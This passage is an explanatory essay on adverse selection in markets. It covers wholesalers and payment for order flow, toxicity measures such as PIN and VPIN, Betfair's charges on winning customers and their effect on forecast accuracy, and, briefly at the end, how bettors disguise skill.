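By the same reasoning, the market maker buys at 100 − α. The *half-spread*, the distance from the best public estimate of the value to either price, therefore equals the informed fraction of orders, in dollars. It is 10 cents if 10% of traders are informed and 20 cents if 20% are. More generally, the half-spread is the informed fraction multiplied by the value per share of the informed traders' knowledge, which is $1 here. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same linear relation from more general assumptions.

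Among 1,000 traders, the 100 informed ones gain 90 cents each and the 900 uninformed ones lose 10 cents each. The gains and losses both total $90, so the market maker earns nothing.

Each trade is also evidence about the share's value. After one purchase, the chance that the share is worth $101 rises from 50% to 55%, and the best estimate rises to $100.10, the price the buyer paid. As trades accumulate, the estimate approaches the true value and the spread shrinks. Glosten and Milgrom found that doubling the informed share of traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at any given estimate, but the market absorbs the information in about a quarter of the time.

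The calculation assumes that uninformed traders will trade at any price. If a wider spread instead drives some of them away, the informed share rises and the spread widens again. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, with 30% of traders informed, there may be no selling price at which the market maker breaks even, in which case customers cannot buy at all.

### When a wholesaler takes the uninformed orders

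Retail traders, individuals who trade for themselves, seldom know more than the market. US retail brokers send most of their customers' orders to *wholesalers*, market-making firms that fill them directly instead of on an exchange. *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2023) puts retail trading at close to 20% of US volume and reports that Citadel Securities and Virtu handle more than 70% of that retail volume. A wholesaler keeps part of the spread and may pay the broker another part, called *payment for order flow*. The customer gets the rest as *price improvement*, a better price than the best one quoted on the exchanges.

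Suppose 1,000 traders all use one exchange, and 100 of them are informed. A wholesaler then takes 500 of the orders, none from informed traders, and charges its customers a half-spread of 15 cents.

| | Everyone on the exchange | After the wholesaler takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Informed share on the exchange | 10% | 20% |
| Exchange half-spread | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Wholesaler's half-spread | – | $0.15 |
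| Reported price improvement | – | $0.05 |
| Cost to the wholesaler's 500 customers | $50 | $75 |
| Cost to the other 400 uninformed traders | $40 | $80 |
| Informed traders' gain | $90 | $80 |
| Wholesaler's gain | – | $75 |

The wholesaler can truthfully report that it beat the exchange's price by 5 cents a share, even though its customers now pay 15 cents instead of 10. The exchange's price is a poor benchmark because the wholesaler's own business made it worse. Global Trading's *Who’s More Competitive* makes a similar objection: orders on exchanges are more toxic on average, so their spreads aren't directly comparable with wholesalers'. Global Trading's *Six market makers delivered $461m price improvement for US retail in April* reports a large total, but such a total can't show what the same customers would have paid if everyone had traded together.

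The example's result depends on several assumptions. Market makers on the exchange have no costs except their losses to informed traders, and compete until they break even. The wholesaler recognises uninformed orders without mistakes. Traders don't change how much or where they trade when costs change. Most importantly, the wholesaler faces too little competition to force its price down. Its customers cost it nothing to serve, so several wholesalers competing on price would charge them nothing, and any charge below 10 cents would leave them better off than before. The result also depends on the broker. If the wholesaler passed 5 of its 15 cents to the broker, and the broker cut its commission by the same amount, the customers would be back where they started.

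More generally, if the wholesaler takes a share w of all orders, the exchange's half-spread rises from α to α ÷ (1 − w). The wholesaler's customers then gain only if the price improvement, as a fraction of the exchange's half-spread, is greater than w. In the example, the improvement is 25% and w is 50%, so they lose. If the wholesaler had taken only 20% of orders, the exchange's half-spread would have risen to 12.5 cents. With a 25% improvement, the wholesaler's customers would have paid 9.4 cents, less than the original 10 cents.

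The split also makes each venue's data unrepresentative of traders in general. Someone who studied only the exchange would conclude that 20% of traders are informed, while someone who studied only the wholesaler would conclude that none are. The exchange's records in this example contain too much skilled trading, unlike the records of a sportsbook that limits winners, which contain too little skilled betting.

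### How to measure toxicity

*Toxic flow* consists of orders after which the price tends to move against the market maker who filled them. The most direct way to detect it is to compare the price of a trade with the market price some time later, much as closing line value compares a bettor's odds with the final ones:

half-spread paid = price impact + realised half-spread

Suppose a customer buys at $100.10 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $100. Five minutes later, the midpoint is $100.06. The customer paid a half-spread of 10 cents, the price impact was 6 cents, and the market maker kept the other 4. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the average price impact equals the whole half-spread.

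A single trade is weak evidence that a trader is informed, because prices also move for unrelated reasons and the result depends on how long after the trade the analyst checks the price. US disclosures have used a five-minute interval, which Global Trading considers inadequate for judging high-frequency trading. It reported that there were plans to add intervals as short as fifty milliseconds.

An analyst who can't link trades to customers can instead look for imbalances between buying and selling. The *probability of informed trading*, or PIN, is an estimate of the informed share of orders based on such imbalances. Suppose that on one day in five, some traders have private news and place 100 extra orders, all on the same side. Uninformed traders place 90 buy orders and 90 sell orders every day. Then:

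PIN = (0.2 × 100) ÷ (0.2 × 100 + 90 + 90) = 10%

The analyst sees only the daily totals, which are about 90 buy orders and 90 sell orders on quiet days, and 190 on one side and 90 on the other on days with private news. Fitting a model to many days of totals gives estimates of how often private news arrives and how many orders informed and uninformed traders place. These estimates give the probability that an order comes from an informed trader, known as PIN. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) shows that if good and bad news are equally likely, the opening spread equals PIN multiplied by the range of possible values. With a PIN of 10% and a share worth either $99 or $101, the spread is 10% of $2, or 20 cents, which is a half-spread of 10 cents. But uninformed traders who all buy during a craze can look informed by this measure,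 and an informed trader who splits a large order over several days is harder to spot.

Daily totals are too slow for markets where computers trade many times a second. Easley and colleagues therefore proposed a version called VPIN, which divides trading into buckets of equal volume. A bucket might hold 40,000 futures contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. If buyers initiated the trades for 24,000 of those contracts and sellers for 16,000, the imbalance is 8,000, or 20% of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this percentage over recent buckets. It updates more often in busy periods because the buckets fill faster.

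In earlier work, the three researchers had found that VPIN rose in the hours before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They suggested that market makers could use it to manage risk and regulators could use it as a warning. They had also applied for a patent on VPIN.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from trades in the same S&P 500 futures and found a much weaker warning. Just before the crash, VPIN was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of those in the sample. It reached its record high only after the crash ended.

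Andersen and Bondarenko also found a flaw in how VPIN counts trades. The original version labels everything traded within a minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. In quiet periods, a fixed-volume bucket may contain trades from many minutes, whose labels partly cancel out, but in a busy market a single minute can fill the bucket and make it look completely one-sided. VPIN therefore rises with trading volume even when buyers and sellers are evenly matched. When Andersen and Bondarenko labeled trades in blocks of equal volume instead of by the minute, VPIN's correlation with volatility changed from positive to negative.

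VPIN's inventors replied in a comment also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012), complaining that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate." By then they preferred a version that divides each interval's volume between buyers and sellers according to how far the price moved. But Andersen and Bondarenko found that this version had exceeded its pre-crash level on even more days, 49 in all. They also found, in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), that VPIN did not improve volatility forecasts once they allowed for current volume and volatility. A market maker can observe both directly, so the case for using VPIN as an alarm is weak.

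### Scoring clients and their trades

PIN and VPIN describe a whole market, but a broker knows which client sent each order. In *Detecting toxic flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2026) studied 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with LMAX Broker from June to October 2022. They call a trade toxic if the client could have reversed it at a profit within a set time. By this definition, 6.6% of the trades were toxic within one second and 71% within 70 seconds.

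The second figure doesn't mean that the clients were skilled, because exchange rates fluctuate and nearly every trade will be profitable at some moment if the broker waits long enough. If the rate moves at random and its standard deviation over the chosen period equals the spread, about 32% of trades will become toxic by chance. Over a period four times as long, 62% will. The choice of period can also reverse a ranking of clients. One of the six had the highest share of toxic trades at one second (8.3%) and the lowest at 70 seconds (63.9%).

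Cartea and colleagues say that brokers commonly treat toxicity as a property of the client. They represented this practice with a running average of past toxicity, which predicted toxic trades about as well as guessing. A neural network did better by combining market conditions with each client's holdings and recent trading. It did much worse without the client information, so a client's history is useful when combined with market conditions at the time of the trade.

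The broker in the study fills every order at the quoted price. It keeps the trades it expects to be harmless and offsets the others by making the same trade on the exchange. Unlike a stake limit, this leaves the client's record intact, and the client may never notice. The reported profits are probably too high, because the comparison uses whichever cutoff turned out most profitable for each method. They also come from one broker and one currency pair.

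### Rejecting trades and restricting access

A market maker can protect itself by updating its prices faster, since some informed traders profit only from quotes that are out of date. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), by Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, most of whom work for a crypto company, calculates how much screening would give the same protection. On Ethereum, a blockchain that processes trades in batches, a quote can stay fixed for about 12 seconds. If price changes followed a bell curve, their typical size would grow with the square root of time, so a quote fixed for one second would face about 29% (1 ÷ √12) as much price movement as one fixed for 12 seconds. A market maker with a 12-second quote would have to reject about 71% of informed orders to offer the same spread as one with a one-second quote.

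With actual prices from June to August 2026, the requirement was at least 84.5%. Prices didn't move in 73% of seconds, so a quote fixed for only one second was safer than the bell curve implies. Ethereum's automated trading pools must fill every valid order, so they can't screen traders and speed is their only defence.

In currency trading, some market makers use *last look*, the right to reject a trade after the customer requests it at the quoted price. Stenfors and Susai (2018) explain that it was meant to protect market makers from potentially toxic orders from high-frequency traders. They add that Barclays, BNP Paribas and Credit Suisse paid fines in 2015 over their use of it.

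Last look can also hurt uninformed customers. Suppose a customer asks to buy 100 times at $100.10, when the midpoint is $100. While the market maker decides, the midpoint rises by 20 cents half the time and falls by 20 cents half the time. If the market maker accepts every request, the customer pays an average of 10 cents more than the new midpoint. If it rejects the 50 requests where the price rose, the customer completes only the other 50 and pays 30 cents more than the new midpoint on each. The record of completed trades then makes an ordinary customer look unusually bad at trading. A log that included the rejected requests would correct this, as a log of refused bets does for a sports bettor. A market maker that rejected trades after equally large moves in either direction would not create this bias.

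*Dark pools* are private venues that don't display orders, and their operators can restrict who trades there or let customers choose whom to avoid. Even without such rules, informed traders can be less likely to trade. Many pools match buyers and sellers at the midpoint of the exchange's bid and ask prices, so each order needs another on the opposite side. Suppose 100 uninformed buyers, 100 uninformed sellers and 50 informed buyers enter. The 150 buyers compete for 100 sellers, so each buyer has a two-thirds chance of trading, and every seller trades. Uninformed traders complete 83% of their orders on average, and informed traders only 67%. Adadurov and colleagues attribute this argument to an earlier model by Zhu, in which informed traders who fail to trade in the pool move to the exchange.

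Customers usually have to trust the operator's account of its screening. Barclays advertised a service called Liquidity Profiling, which was supposed to monitor traders in its US dark pool and protect customers from aggressive ones. In June 2014, New York's attorney general sued the bank, alleging that it had misled investors about how much high-frequency trading the pool contained. According to the complaint, Barclays used a chart as evidence that little of the pool's trading was aggressive, but the chart left out the pool's largest participant, a high-frequency firm.

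The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found that Barclays had not policed the pool continuously as promised. The bank had also overridden its own ratings to move some aggressive traders into the safest categories, so customers who had asked to avoid such traders could still be matched with them. Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million in January 2016 to settle both cases.

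### Whether retail customers gain

The main defence of separating retail orders is that they are cheaper to fill, so retail customers shouldn't have to pay for the losses dealers make to informed traders. *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?* (Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara, 1996), an early test of this argument, compared trades in the same stocks on the New York and Cincinnati exchanges. Dealers in Cincinnati bought orders from brokers. The information content of the orders differed significantly between the two exchanges, as it would if the Cincinnati dealers were buying mainly uninformed orders.

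In *What is the value of retail order flow?*, Hoffmann and Jank (2024) used regulatory data to compare five German firms that specialise in retail orders with 21 that trade mainly on public markets. On average, prices did not move against the retail specialists after a trade. The specialists earned 2.55 cents per €100 traded, compared with 3.82 cents for the other firms, but took far less risk. Their Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability, was 17.85, compared with 7.42 for the other firms. Hoffmann and Jank estimated that the specialists would be willing to give up about 60% of their revenue to keep receiving retail orders.

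German retail orders are therefore cheap to fill, and the firms that fill them keep much of the benefit. The study doesn't show what customers would pay on a public market. The European Union has nevertheless decided to ban payment for order flow from 2026.

In the US, Dyhrberg and colleagues estimated the effect of moving retail orders to exchanges, using monthly reports from 14 exchanges and eight wholesalers on 8,165 stocks between January 2019 and March 2022. Wholesalers gave retail customers an average price improvement of 24% of the quoted spread, compared with 3% for orders on exchanges. Retail orders also had 31% less price impact. If retail orders make up a fifth of trading, adding them to the exchanges' orders would reduce the exchanges' average price impact by only 0.2 × 31%, or about 6%. Retail customers would lose much more in price improvement than they would gain from a narrower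 spread.

In their own calculation, Dyhrberg and colleagues also allow for the thinner profit margins on exchanges, and still find that the move would cost retail customers close to $1 billion a month. Institutions such as investment funds would gain because they would trade among less informed orders. The estimate assumes that market makers on the exchanges would accept the same margins on the extra orders.

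Part of the reported price improvement may be available without a wholesaler. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow* reports a randomised trial in which random stocks were bought and sold at random times through different brokers. Orders that went directly to the market also got significantly better prices than the official best quote. This suggests the quote is a weak benchmark, though the 3% figure for exchanges in Dyhrberg's much larger sample suggests the problem is small for most orders.

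Studies that rely on public trading data have a more serious problem, because those data don't label retail trades. Researchers usually identify them by prices that include a fraction of a cent, which wholesalers often use to improve slightly on the exchange's price. Battalio, Jennings and colleagues describe an experiment in which this method recognised only about 35% of known retail trades, and confused purchases with sales in 28% of those it recognised. Dyhrberg and colleagues, who used the venues' own reports instead, note that the method tends to miss trades with no price improvement. A study that used it to measure average price improvement would therefore be selecting trades by their price improvement.

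Competition determines how much of the saving reaches customers, and the evidence on this is mixed. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying a share and selling it again ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000. The orders were identical, but wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for them. Wholesalers may be basing their prices on each broker's typical customer, which would itself be a form of screening, or some brokers may bargain harder.

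In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) used 150,000 randomised trades to compare wholesalers that served the same broker. Some wholesalers were persistently more expensive, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent their orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by their past prices cut trading costs by 34%. After a new wholesaler entered the market, the existing ones reduced costs by 14%.

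Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2025) report the opposite effect in *The retail execution quality landscape*, the published version of their study, finding that the entry of a large new wholesaler raised costs because existing firms lost economies of scale. Huang's team measured its own trades at particular brokers, while Dyhrberg's used monthly totals for the whole market, so the two results may describe different customers, and neither shows whether wholesalers compete hard enough.

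Even an order that is certain to be uninformed may not get the best price. In the newsletter *Quant Papers (Market MicroStructure, Algo Trading and HFT)*, Charles X (2026) summarises a study of retail savings plans that buy funds on a fixed schedule. The timing of these purchases carries no information about a fund's value, but the purchases received slightly worse prices. If adverse selection alone determined the spread, they should have been among the cheapest orders to place.

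Separating retail orders doesn't always make trading more expensive for everyone else. Garriott and Walton (2018), in *Retail order flow segmentation*, studied a New York Stock Exchange facility that offered special prices only to retail traders. After it opened, spreads narrowed slightly in stocks that traded heavily there, both inside the facility and in the main market. The 1,000-trader example predicts a wider spread in the main market. The result may differ because the facility attracted orders that would otherwise have gone to wholesalers, so the main market had few retail orders to lose.

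Some theory also favours wholesalers. In *Order Routing and Market Quality*, Çetin and Danilova (2026) compare an open exchange with wholesalers who compete on price for retail orders. They find that when those filling the orders are risk-averse, every type of retail trader, including the informed, prefers the wholesalers, and most measures of liquidity are unaffected. But their model assumes the price competition that was missing from the example. Dyhrberg and colleagues also cite Hu and Murphy, who argue that a concentrated wholesale industry widens spreads on exchanges and gives retail customers little price improvement.

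Dyhrberg and colleagues describe moving retail orders back to exchanges as a subsidy from retail investors to institutions. In the example, when everyone traded on one exchange, they all paid 10 cents, including customers who cost nothing to serve. But the split doubled the cost for the 400 uninformed traders who stayed on the exchange. Pension funds are often in that position, so someone who saves a few cents on their own trades may lose part of that saving through their pension.

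## Whether prices get worse when the best-informed leave

A venue that drives away informed people may lose the information in their bets and trades, making its prices worse forecasts. But informed traders also discourage other people from trading and doing research, so prices could stay as accurate without them, or even improve. The most direct test came in 2011, when Betfair imposed a charge on its most successful customers. Betfair's odds predicted winners about as well afterwards, though the margin of error was wide.

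### Two opposite predictions

Suppose a horse's odds imply a 20% chance of winning, and a bettor who has watched it train puts the chance at 30%. The bettor will keep backing the horse until its odds imply close to 30%. If that bettor leaves and nobody else has the information, the odds stay wrong.

*The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets* (Brown, 2014) describes a 1992 model by Fishman and Hagerty that supports the opposite prediction, that prices can improve when insiders can't trade. Others then have more reason to gather information, because they no longer risk betting against someone who knows more. Suppose an insider's estimates of horses' chances are typically wrong by 4 percentage points. Outside researchers are typically wrong by 10 points each, but their errors are independent, so averaging nine of their estimates cuts the error to 10 ÷ √9, or 3.3 points. If the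 insider's departure attracts nine researchers, and the odds reflect their average, the odds become more accurate. If it attracts only four, the error is 5 points and the odds get worse.

*ForesightFlow* (2026) cites Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument that prices can't contain all the available information if information is costly, because if they did, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it. A venue that takes most of its winners' profits therefore weakens the incentive to do research for everyone who hopes to win. Careless traders can push prices away from the truth, but *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that informed traders earn less without them and so gather less information.

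### How insiders affect a bookmaker's odds

In the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin modelled a bookmaker who knows that some customers already know the result, but doesn't know which ones. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, makes the other customers more realistic. They disagree about each team's chances but are right on average, and they bet only if the odds look good to them.

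Suppose two teams are evenly matched, ordinary bettors' estimates of each team's chance range from 44% to 56%, and each dollar bet costs the bookmaker two cents to handle. With no insiders and no competitors, the bookmaker does best by offering odds of about 1.87 on each team. At those odds, it makes 4.5 cents after costs on each dollar from ordinary bettors, but would lose 89 cents on each dollar from an insider, who always wins. It would therefore need about $20 in ordinary bets to cover the loss on each insider dollar. It can't cut the odds much, because even the most optimistic bettors won't accept less than 1.79.

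Insiders therefore lower everyone's odds, but only slightly before the market collapses. If insiders hold 2.5% of the money available for betting, the best odds for the bookmaker fall from 1.871 to 1.866, and it loses money even at those odds. Whelan calculates that it could then make a profit only on matches where the favourite's chance of winning is above 67%. If insiders hold 5% of the money, that chance must be above 85%, and with many more insiders no match is profitable.

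These thresholds are higher as a share of actual betting, because insiders always bet, whereas about 60% of the ordinary bettors in the example find neither team's odds attractive. Insiders with 2.5% of the available money would place about 6% of the bets. The model also makes insiders unusually expensive to the bookmaker. A skilled bettor with a 3% edge would cost the bookmaker about five cents per dollar bet, including handling, and the profit on one dollar bet by an ordinary bettor would nearly cover that.

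Many researchers have used another of Shin's models to estimate insiders' share of betting from the odds alone. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, shows that the method mistakes a bookmaker's margin for insiders' winnings. It assumes that bookmakers pay out everything they take in, which for an evenly matched contest gives:

estimated insider share = 2 ÷ decimal odds − 1

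At odds of 1.91 on each team, the estimate is 4.7% even if there are no insiders. The bookmaker keeps about 4.5% of the stakes, but the method assumes that it keeps nothing and therefore attributes the low odds to insiders' winnings.

The estimated insider share had a correlation with the bookmakers' margin of 0.99 in data on 84,230 football matches and 0.97 in tennis. The estimated share was 2.4% for England's Premier League and 4.7% for Scotland's fourth tier, where the margin was also about twice as high. Inside information may be easier to get in minor leagues, but Whelan suggests other reasons for their higher margins, such as weaker competition and higher research costs per dollar bet.

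### Betfair's charge on its biggest winners

Betfair once advertised that winners were welcome, but in September 2008 it introduced a *premium charge*, which brought successful customers' total charges up to at least 20% of their profits. Cobb (2008) reported in *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges* that it would affect fewer than 0.5% of customers. In June 2011, Betfair announced a higher charge of 40% to 60% for customers who had made more than £250,000, had bet in more than 1,000 markets, and had paid less than 40% of their profits in charges. Betfair ignored any market that had produced more than half of a customer's profits, to avoid penalising one lucky win.

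Betfair expected the new charge to affect about 0.1% of its customers. In the racing forum thread *Betfair issue lengthy suicide note*, Librettist quotes a news report of 3.8 million registered users, so the charge would have applied to about 3,800 people.

Brown treated the change as a natural experiment and compared 5,268 British and Irish horse races before 20 June 2011 with 6,039 after it. For each horse, Brown collected the Betfair and bookmakers' odds at the start of the race. The bookmakers' odds served as a control, because they should also have become less accurate if the races had become harder to predict.

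Brown first checked whether informed bettors had left. If they had, the people posting offers on Betfair would lose less to them and could offer everyone better odds, just as a market maker can narrow its spread. Average odds on Betfair rose from 49/1 to 55/1, while the bookmakers' average stayed near 20/1. Betfair's odds rose by about 6.1 more than the bookmakers' did, with a standard error of 1.2.

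Brown then measured how well the odds predicted winners, using a score called pseudo-R². The score is 0 if the odds don't help tell winners from losers, and 1 if they identify every winner with certainty.

| | 1 January–19 June 2011 | 20 June–26 December 2011 | 27 December 2011–17 June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | 0.1453 | 0.1383 | 0.1450 |
| Bookmakers | 0.1330 | 0.1277 | 0.1337 |
| Betfair's lead | 0.0123 | 0.0106 | 0.0112 |

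Both sets of odds became slightly worse in the second half of 2011, and Betfair's lead shrank by 0.0016. Brown added the last period, with 5,340 more races, in case informed bettors had taken time to leave. That period also allows a fairer comparison because it covers the same months of the year as the first. By then, Betfair's score was almost back to its original level, and its lead was only 0.0011 smaller than before the charge.

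A second measure gave a similar result. Before the charge, there was a 79.15% chance that a randomly chosen winner had shorter odds than a randomly chosen loser, both on Betfair and at the bookmakers. In the second half of 2011, the figure fell to 78.81% on Betfair and 78.74% at the bookmakers.

Brown concluded that most of the information had come from the many customers the charge didn't affect. But the statistical test couldn't rule out a large loss of accuracy. When Brown calculated the score separately for each day, Betfair's relative change was −0.0024 (standard error 0.0087), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.019 to +0.015. At the lower end, Betfair would have lost more than its lead over the bookmakers.

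That interval is probably wider than necessary. The test treated each day's Betfair and bookmaker scores as unrelated, although both came from the same races and a surprising winner would lower both. Comparing the two scores day by day would have removed much of the variation they share.

The results for different kinds of race slightly support Fishman and Hagerty's prediction. At weekends, when more amateurs are free to bet, Betfair's score rose by 0.004 while the bookmakers' fell by 0.005. On weekdays, Betfair's score fell by more than the bookmakers' did. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some changed direction depending on the method. In races for horses that had never won, Betfair did slightly worse than the bookmakers when Brown pooled the races, but slightly better when comparing daily scores.

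### How much the Betfair result can explain

Brown had no data on individual accounts, so couldn't count how many of the affected bettors left. The rise in average odds is weak evidence that many did, because the average depends heavily on a few long shots. If the odds on one horse in a hundred lengthen from 300 to 1 to 900 to 1, the average rises by 6, though that horse's implied chance of winning falls only from 0.33% to 0.11%. The median odds on Betfair were 14 to 1 before and after the charge.

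A change in the mix of races could also have raised the average. Races for horses that had never won, which tend to have longer odds, rose from 16% to 19% of the sample. Outsiders' odds are much longer on Betfair than at bookmakers, so extra outsiders would raise Betfair's average more than the bookmakers'. Brown's controls for the type of race don't correct for this, because they assume each type changes both averages by the same amount.

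Many of the affected bettors had reason to stay. The charge applied to profits, so a bettor who expected to gain £1,000 from a series of bets would still expect to keep at least £400. In an extreme example, though, Brown calculates that £1 on one winning favourite would have earned £1.07 at Betdaq, a rival exchange, but only 45p at Betfair after the full charge. However, winners could offset losses on other races against the charge, and an exchange with fewer customers may not accept bets as large.

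Even if they left, their information may not have been about which horse would win. According to the report Librettist quotes, the successful customers made most of their profits from trading and from betting during races. A trader who backs a horse at odds of 6.0 and then bets against it at 5.5 can lock in a profit whichever horse wins. If such traders left, prices could get worse in the minutes before a race, or during it, without affecting the odds at the start, the only odds Brown tested.

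A smaller problem is that Brown counts races from 20 June as affected, but Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more* gives 18 July as the date the charge began. About 15% of the second period therefore came before anyone had to pay it. This would slightly dilute any effect in that period, but not in the 2012 races.

The bookmakers are a poor control if they copy Betfair's odds, because their score would then fall when Betfair's did. If it fell by three-quarters as much, a true loss of 0.0064 on Betfair would reduce its lead over them by only 0.0016. But both scores recovered in 2012, which makes a large hidden loss less likely, unless the races had also become easier to predict.

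Informed bettors could also have moved to Betdaq or the bookmakers, and other people could have carried their information back by betting on Betfair whenever its odds differed from those elsewhere. Brown thinks commission and rapid price changes before a race would limit this. To the extent that it happened, Betfair's odds stayed accurate because other venues still accepted the bettors it had driven away. The odds might have become less accurate if every venue had excluded those bettors.

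The charge also left many skilled customers on Betfair. The original 20% charge covered about 0.5% of customers, and the new rate affected only about a fifth of that group. Brown's result is therefore compatible with information being spread across the whole crowd or held mainly by a few thousand serious bettors just below the new threshold. Brown calls the affected group the cream of the insiders, citing estimates that insiders make up about 2% of horse-racing bettors, but those estimates come from the kind of method Whelan criticises.

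### Venues that accept winners

Some venues try to keep informed customers and use what they know. Whelan's 2024 paper says that Pinnacle, a bookmaker known for placing few restrictions on winners, still profiles its customers and moves its odds more readily after a bet from someone with a successful record. Pinnacle may lose money on that bet, but it can then offer everyone else more accurate odds.

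Bookmakers that limit customers can also learn from small bets. Whelan describes them accepting only small stakes when they first post odds, then adjusting the odds before taking larger bets. This works only if skilled bettors still think the small bets are worth making.

Exchanges need people to post offers. SBC News' *Market Makers Delight! Smarkets introduces new ‘1% pro-tier’ commission* (2018) reports that Smarkets, a smaller rival of Betfair, cut its usual 2% commission to 1% for customers who act as market makers. Betfair still charges its biggest winners more, but less than it once did. According to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025*, Betfair replaced its premium charge with an "Expert Fee" on 6 January 2025. Customers who make less than £25,000 in 52 weeks don't pay it. The rate is 20% for those who make between £25,000 and £100,000, and 40% for those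 who make more.

Betfair's football odds seem to have been good forecasts even under the old charge. Whelan's study of betting exchanges found no bias in the odds before kick-off across more than 200,000 matches between 2022 and 2024. But unbiased odds can still lack information. If home teams win 45% of matches, giving every home team a 45% chance would be right on average but wouldn't distinguish strong teams from weak ones.

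Odds during matches were less reliable. In the second half, bets on unlikely outcomes lost heavily, even for customers who had posted their own offers. Whelan suggests that traders overestimate the chance of a late comeback. Skilled traders could profit by betting against comebacks. The premium charge may have reduced their incentive to do so, but Whelan didn't test this.

Researchers could use the 2025 change to repeat Brown's test in reverse. If high charges had kept useful information out, prices should have improved when the top rate fell from 60% to 40%. Racing Post reports that the amount traded on British horse races had already fallen every year since 2016, partly because of checks on whether customers could afford their losses, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the new fee from the effect of that decline.

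### How many traders supply the information

The Jerusalem Post describes a 2026 working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung that attributes most price discovery on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, to about 3% of its traders. *Price discovery* is how trades move a price towards the correct value. The paper covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) gives the exact share as 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, and says the researchers identified them with a sign-randomisation test. This test checks whether an account did better than it would have if a coin toss had chosen its side of each trade.

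Some of these accounts may only have been lucky. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that only 44% of the traders classed as skilled still qualified in data not used to select them. That is still far more than chance would produce if about 3% of all traders qualify.

Brown's result is consistent with a small minority of customers supplying most of the information. If that minority were 3% of Betfair's customers, removing the top 0.1% of customers would still have left about 97% of the group. The loss of information could be much larger if the top 0.1% placed most of the group's money, but Brown had no data on how much they bet.

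The best-informed people may also matter less than their effect on individual prices suggests. The Polymarket researchers flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders because they opened shortly before one event and stopped trading after it. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but in too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy. Removing them would make little difference to average accuracy, though it could make some forecasts much worse.

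Trading on Kalshi is also highly concentrated. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied $338 million of election trading there in the month before the 2024 US election. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Whether they bet on Republicans or Democrats was unrelated to how their home areas voted. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns.

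Crane and Strumpf's model, in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by the money they trade, shows how limits on heavy traders could bias a price. Suppose half of voters are Democrats, but Democrats place 72% of the money and rate their candidate's chance 10 points higher than Republicans do. Democrats' share of the money exceeds their share of voters by 22 percentage points, so the price is 0.22 × 10, or 2.2 points, too high. If heavy traders of both parties hold the same beliefs and do nearly all the trading, the bias almost disappears. A cap on each person's stake shifts weight back to smaller traders, whose beliefs differ by party.

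PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, provides some evidence that prices get worse when the best-informed traders leave. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. In 2024, PredictIt forecast the national result less accurately than four markets without such a cap. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.219, compared with 0.166 to 0.185 for the other markets.

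But those scores depend on one election. PredictIt's score is roughly what a market would get by giving Trump a constant 53% chance, and the others' scores are roughly what it would get with a constant 57% to 59%. If Harris had won, PredictIt would have had the best score of the five. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also notes that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from markets with strict limits on each trader's position.

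Heavy trading on Kalshi also doesn't prove that the information originated there. Trading volume was about $3.6 billion in Polymarket's presidential market and just over $250 million in Kalshi's. Some of Kalshi's busiest traders may have copied Polymarket's prices, and Kalshi's records alone can't show how many did.

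## How participants hide skill when skill is penalised

Limits and bans also distort the records of skilled people who avoid them, because people who expect to be punished for winning have a reason to appear to be losing. Some bettors deliberately mix bad bets with good ones. Others bet through *proxy accounts*, which belong to friends, relatives or paid helpers, although sportsbooks usually forbid this. Appearing to lose can also bring rewards. For example, DraftKings offered VIP treatment to the reporter who imitated a compulsive gambler.

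### Bad bets, borrowed accounts and cover plays

Suppose a bettor places a hundred $100 bets with an average edge of 3%, for an expected profit of $300. To hide this edge, the bettor adds fifty $100 bets on randomly chosen teams at odds of 1.91, which lose 4.5% on average. The added bets have an expected loss of $225, so the total expected profit falls to $75 and the return on money staked falls to 0.5%. Measured by return, the bettor now appears one-sixth as skilled as they are. The bettor comes out ahead only if the disguise keeps the account open for at least four times as many good bets.

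Mixing in random bets probably won't hide skill from a sportsbook that watches closing line value. If a third of the bets are random and don't beat the closing odds on average, while the good bets beat them by 3 points, the account's average drops to 2 points. With the 5-point spread assumed earlier, the sportsbook would need about 27 bets to notice the skill instead of 11.

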